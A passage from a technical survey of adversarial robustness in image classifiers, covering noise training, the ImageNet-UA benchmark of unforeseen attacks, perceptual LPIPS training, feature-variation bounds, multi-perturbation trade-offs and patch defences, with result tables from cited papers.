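Moving the boundary further away requires an extremely low error rate in noise. At σ = 0.1, a distance of 0.5 allows about three errors in ten million noisy copies, and a distance of 1.0 allows fewer than one in 10²³. Training on noise doesn't bring the error rate anywhere near that low. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

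Real decision boundaries are not flat, so they checked the formula on several networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

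In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula estimates that the boundary with the poodle class is about 0.25 away, which roughly agrees with the 0.19 at which an attack found a poodle error. But the estimate covers only that class, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance.

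A theorem also covers curved boundaries, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than the clean image. If a share μ of the copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The proof uses the fact that, among all sets the noise hits with probability μ, the region on one side of a plane grows most slowly when expanded to include every point within a given distance.

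The theorem does not limit how far the clean image can be from the nearest error. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and still fail on 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, because nearly all of those copies are farther away than 5. Experiments, rather than the theorem, show that real networks also have errors close to the clean image.

Robustness to small perturbations does not always carry over to noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted such perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

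They nevertheless recommend noise as an easy check on new defences, since it requires no attack. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to work only because they made it hard for attacks to follow gradients. None improved accuracy on noisy images. A defence that fails this check deserves suspicion, although the MNIST network would have failed it too.

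The link between noise and l_2 distance does not extend to corruptions in general. The ImageNet accuracies below are for two Inception v3 networks, one with ordinary training and one trained with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4. Each accuracy is an average over five levels of corruption severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
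| Gaussian noise, then saved as a JPEG file | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

In the second row, JPEG compression removes most of the benefit of training on noise, even though people can hardly see the change it makes. Training on noise made the network worse at handling fog and low contrast, which drivers meet far more often than Gaussian noise.

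Errors on ordinary test images can differ in kind from adversarial errors. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial image task with a known true boundary between classes and approximated training on unlimited data. Test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of the obvious mistakes, reducing adversarial errors by roughly 90%. Noise training may therefore help against small perturbations even when the ordinary test score has little room to improve.

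### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Most tests of adversarial training use the same attack the model was trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) describes ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with 19 attacks outside the l_p ball, 18 of them new. Defenders may not train on the attacks used for scoring.

Each attack draws something on the image or distorts it, using the network's gradients to adjust the details. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, and the wood attack overlays concentric rings like those in timber. The other six attacks in the main set warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, pixelate it block by block, shift its colour channels within horizontal bars, cover it with a wavy texture, or overlay coloured polygons. The UA2 score is a network's average accuracy over these eight attacks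 at medium strength. The team ran a study with human participants to check that the images keep their meaning at that strength.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | l_infinity attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | not given | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, l_infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
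| ResNet-50, adversarial, l_2 radius 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, adversarial, l_infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 (large transformer) | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Robustness from adversarial training carries over to unforeseen attacks only a little. Training raised the ResNet-50's score on these attacks from 1.6% to 10.0% with the l_infinity version and 13.9% with the l_2 version, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 points or more. The l_2 version did worse on the l_infinity attack, so choosing a defence by its l_infinity score can mean picking the one that is less robust to unforeseen attacks.

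CutMix, DeepAugment and AugMix alter or mix the training images without an adversary. CutMix gained a few points here and also improved ordinary accuracy, while combining DeepAugment and AugMix hardly helped.

DINOv2, which learned from a very large image collection without labels, has the highest average score in the table despite having no adversarial training. It and the adversarially trained ViT do well against different attacks. With the coloured polygons, DINOv2 kept 46.2% accuracy and the ViT 8.1%. Against the JPEG attack, DINOv2 kept 14.3% and the ViT 52.6%. The separate results are therefore more useful than the average when one of these attacks is known to be more likely. On average, even DINOv2 was wrong on almost three quarters of the attacked images.

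An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), used six attacks and a different score, so its numbers are not comparable with UA2. The earlier score gives a network's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieves. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained against the attack.

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the average score over the six unforeseen attacks was 14.0 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 42.3 for one trained against l_infinity perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. Raising the training limit to 32 levels improved the score against l_infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the six attacks to 31.8, because the stronger training fitted the network more closely to one kind of perturbation. The best l_2-trained network scored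 50.7, about half of what training for each attack separately would give.

AugMix alone looked more useful in this version, raising a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. The older score includes weak forms of each attack, and those may be what AugMix helps against.

Combining the two kinds of training is more promising. Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, another way of altering training images, to adversarial training at 4/255. On the CIFAR-10 version of the newer benchmark, this raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone had a UA2 of 15.0%.

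### Distances that follow human perception

Another approach is to train on a wider set of changes that people would hardly notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure the size of a change with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images. Small warps and colour changes can have a low LPIPS distance even if their l_p norm is large. Perceptual adversarial training uses adversarial examples within a fixed LPIPS distance of each training image.

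How well training with an LPIPS limit protects against other attacks depends on the distance allowed. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, report CIFAR-10 results for an attacker who can choose between l_infinity noise, l_2 noise, small warps and recolouring for each image. Raising the LPIPS limit in training from 0.5 to 1 increased accuracy under this attacker from 2.1% to 27.8%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 71.6%.

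Kaufmann and colleagues found that perceptual training reached a UA2 of 26.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 22.6% for the best l_p-trained network. The gain is modest for a method designed to generalize.

Perceptual training is also weak against its own threat model. Under a strong attack limited to an LPIPS distance of 0.5, the network trained with a limit of 1 had 9.8% accuracy. The attack used in training evidently misses many errors within its limit. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites later work that found vulnerabilities in LPIPS itself and proposed a modified version, R-LPIPS.

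### How far an attack can move the features

Dai and colleagues ask when training against one set of perturbations, S, should help against a larger set, T. They split a network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final classifier that uses those features. The variation of h over T measures how much an attacker using perturbations in T can change an image's features. It is the greatest distance between the features of any two versions of an image that T allows, averaged over images.

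Low variation limits the damage. Take the version of an image in T with the highest loss, and compare it with the original, which both S and T contain. Their features differ by at most the maximum distance for that image. If the final classifier and the loss can magnify a difference in features by a factor of at most L, the loss at the two images differs by at most L times that distance. Averaging over images gives

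loss under T − loss under S ≤ L × (variation over T).

With L = 2 and a variation of 0.3, moving from the expected attack to the unforeseen one raises the loss by at most 0.6.

The defender does not know T, the threat the model will face, so cannot measure variation over it. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function, a rule that bounds variation over T by variation over S, the threat used in training, for every network they consider. They prove that such a rule exists for linear features and l_p balls, provided that the features do not stretch some directions far more than others. If the defender trains only on unaltered images, no such rule exists in general, because variation over a single image is always zero.

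They measured both quantities on 315 saved versions of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Doubling the l_infinity limit from 8/255 to 16/255 increased variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Adding l_infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 to l_2 perturbations of up to 0.5 increased it by a factor of up to 16. A bound 16 times as large will often be useless, although they describe the factors as relatively small. They also tested only one type of network, and the factors might be larger for others.

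The bound suggests adding a penalty for variation over S to adversarial training. The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. In the last column, the attacker may use the training attack, stronger l_infinity and l_2 attacks (up to 12/255 and 1, respectively), small warps or recolouring.

| Training attack | Penalty | Unaltered images | Training attack | Training attack or warps | Any of the attacks |
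|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, 8/255 | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| l_infinity, 8/255 | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| l_2, 0.5 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| l_2, 0.5 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

Without the penalty, an attacker who could also warp the image reduced the l_infinity-trained network's accuracy from 47.5% to 4.4%. Adding the recolouring attack instead left accuracy at 47.5%, so robustness from l_infinity training seems to carry over fully to this unforeseen attack but hardly at all to warping.

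The penalty helped most when combined with perceptual training. With the LPIPS limit of 0.5, it raised accuracy under the four-way attacker from 2.1% to 24.9% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.5 points. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, it raised perceptual training's score from 26.2% to 29.5%.

These results support the penalty more strongly than the bound. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and a poor predictor of the actual loss. The 2024 position paper still lists the lack of theory about when robustness extends to unforeseen attacks as an open problem.

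### Perturbations that require opposite features

Training on several attacks at once does not always give robustness to all of them, because robustness to one can conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with high probability and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

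With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 for class +1 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Two attackers can exploit different parts of this data:

- An l_infinity attacker with a limit of 0.06 lowers every weak feature by that amount. Their sum now averages −300, as it does for class −1. The strong feature barely changes.
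- An l_1 attacker may make changes whose absolute values add up to 2. This is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but it moves the sum of the weak features by no more than 2.

A classifier that uses the strong feature resists the l_infinity attacker, and one that uses the weak features resists the l_1 attacker, but no classifier can do well against both. If the l_infinity attacker alters an example of class +1, the result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. If the l_1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an example of class −1, the result has the same distribution. Any answer that is right for one of them is wrong for the other, so the average of the two error rates is at least 50%.

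A similar argument applies to l_infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. A spatial attacker can move the strong feature to another position and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores every position the strong feature might move to relies on weak features that l_infinity noise can reverse.

Real images need not have this structure, but Tramèr and Boneh found a milder trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained networks on whichever attack was worst for each image. Error under each attack was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for networks trained on that attack alone. The MNIST network trained on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks together seemed robust under gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% when they added gradient-free attacks. Training had masked the network's gradients, which is a reason to test several kinds of attack even against a defence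 trained on all of them.

An attacker can also mix perturbations. A linear classifier that is robust to each of two l_p balls separately is also robust to scaled-down combinations of them. The same does not hold for l_infinity noise and a small rotation, which can be stronger together than either is alone. Experiments on neural networks were consistent with both results.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that training on several attacks multiplies training time roughly by the number of attacks. To save time, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, choose one attack at random for each batch of images and also train a generator of useful noise.

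It is unclear how much such training helps against attacks not on the list. Kang and colleagues trained on l_infinity and l_2 perturbations together, which took twice the computation of l_2 training and raised the score on unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. For the noise generator, Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 51.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best l_p-trained network. But l_p-trained networks elsewhere in the same paper score between 37% and 46%, and about 51% with a much larger set of generated training images, so the advantage may be considerably smaller than that comparison suggests.

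### Adversarially trained networks and patches

None of the eight main attacks in ImageNet-UA is an adversarial patch. The coloured polygons are perhaps the closest, since they are conspicuous shapes placed over the image. ResNet-50s trained against l_infinity and l_2 perturbations had accuracies of 0.7% and 0.3% under that attack, which gives little reason to expect them to resist a patch.

Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy to the ready-made patches of Pintor and colleagues than some ordinary networks did. This seems to suggest that adversarial training helps against patches, but these patches were made on ordinary networks and may exploit features that adversarially trained networks use less. The ResNet-50 in ImageNet-UA was trained on perturbations with an l_2 norm of at most 5, while a 32 by 32 patch can have an l_2 norm of 55.

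A defender who expects both threats could use an adversarially trained network in PatchCleanser, which accepts any classifier. The patch certificate would remain valid for unperturbed scenes, but it depends on the network correctly classifying partly masked images. The l_infinity-trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 54.5% of unmasked ImageNet images, so its certified accuracy would probably be well below the 62.1% that PatchCleanser reached with an ordinary transformer. The adversarially trained ViT, which correctly classifies 76.8% of unaltered images, would be a better choice.
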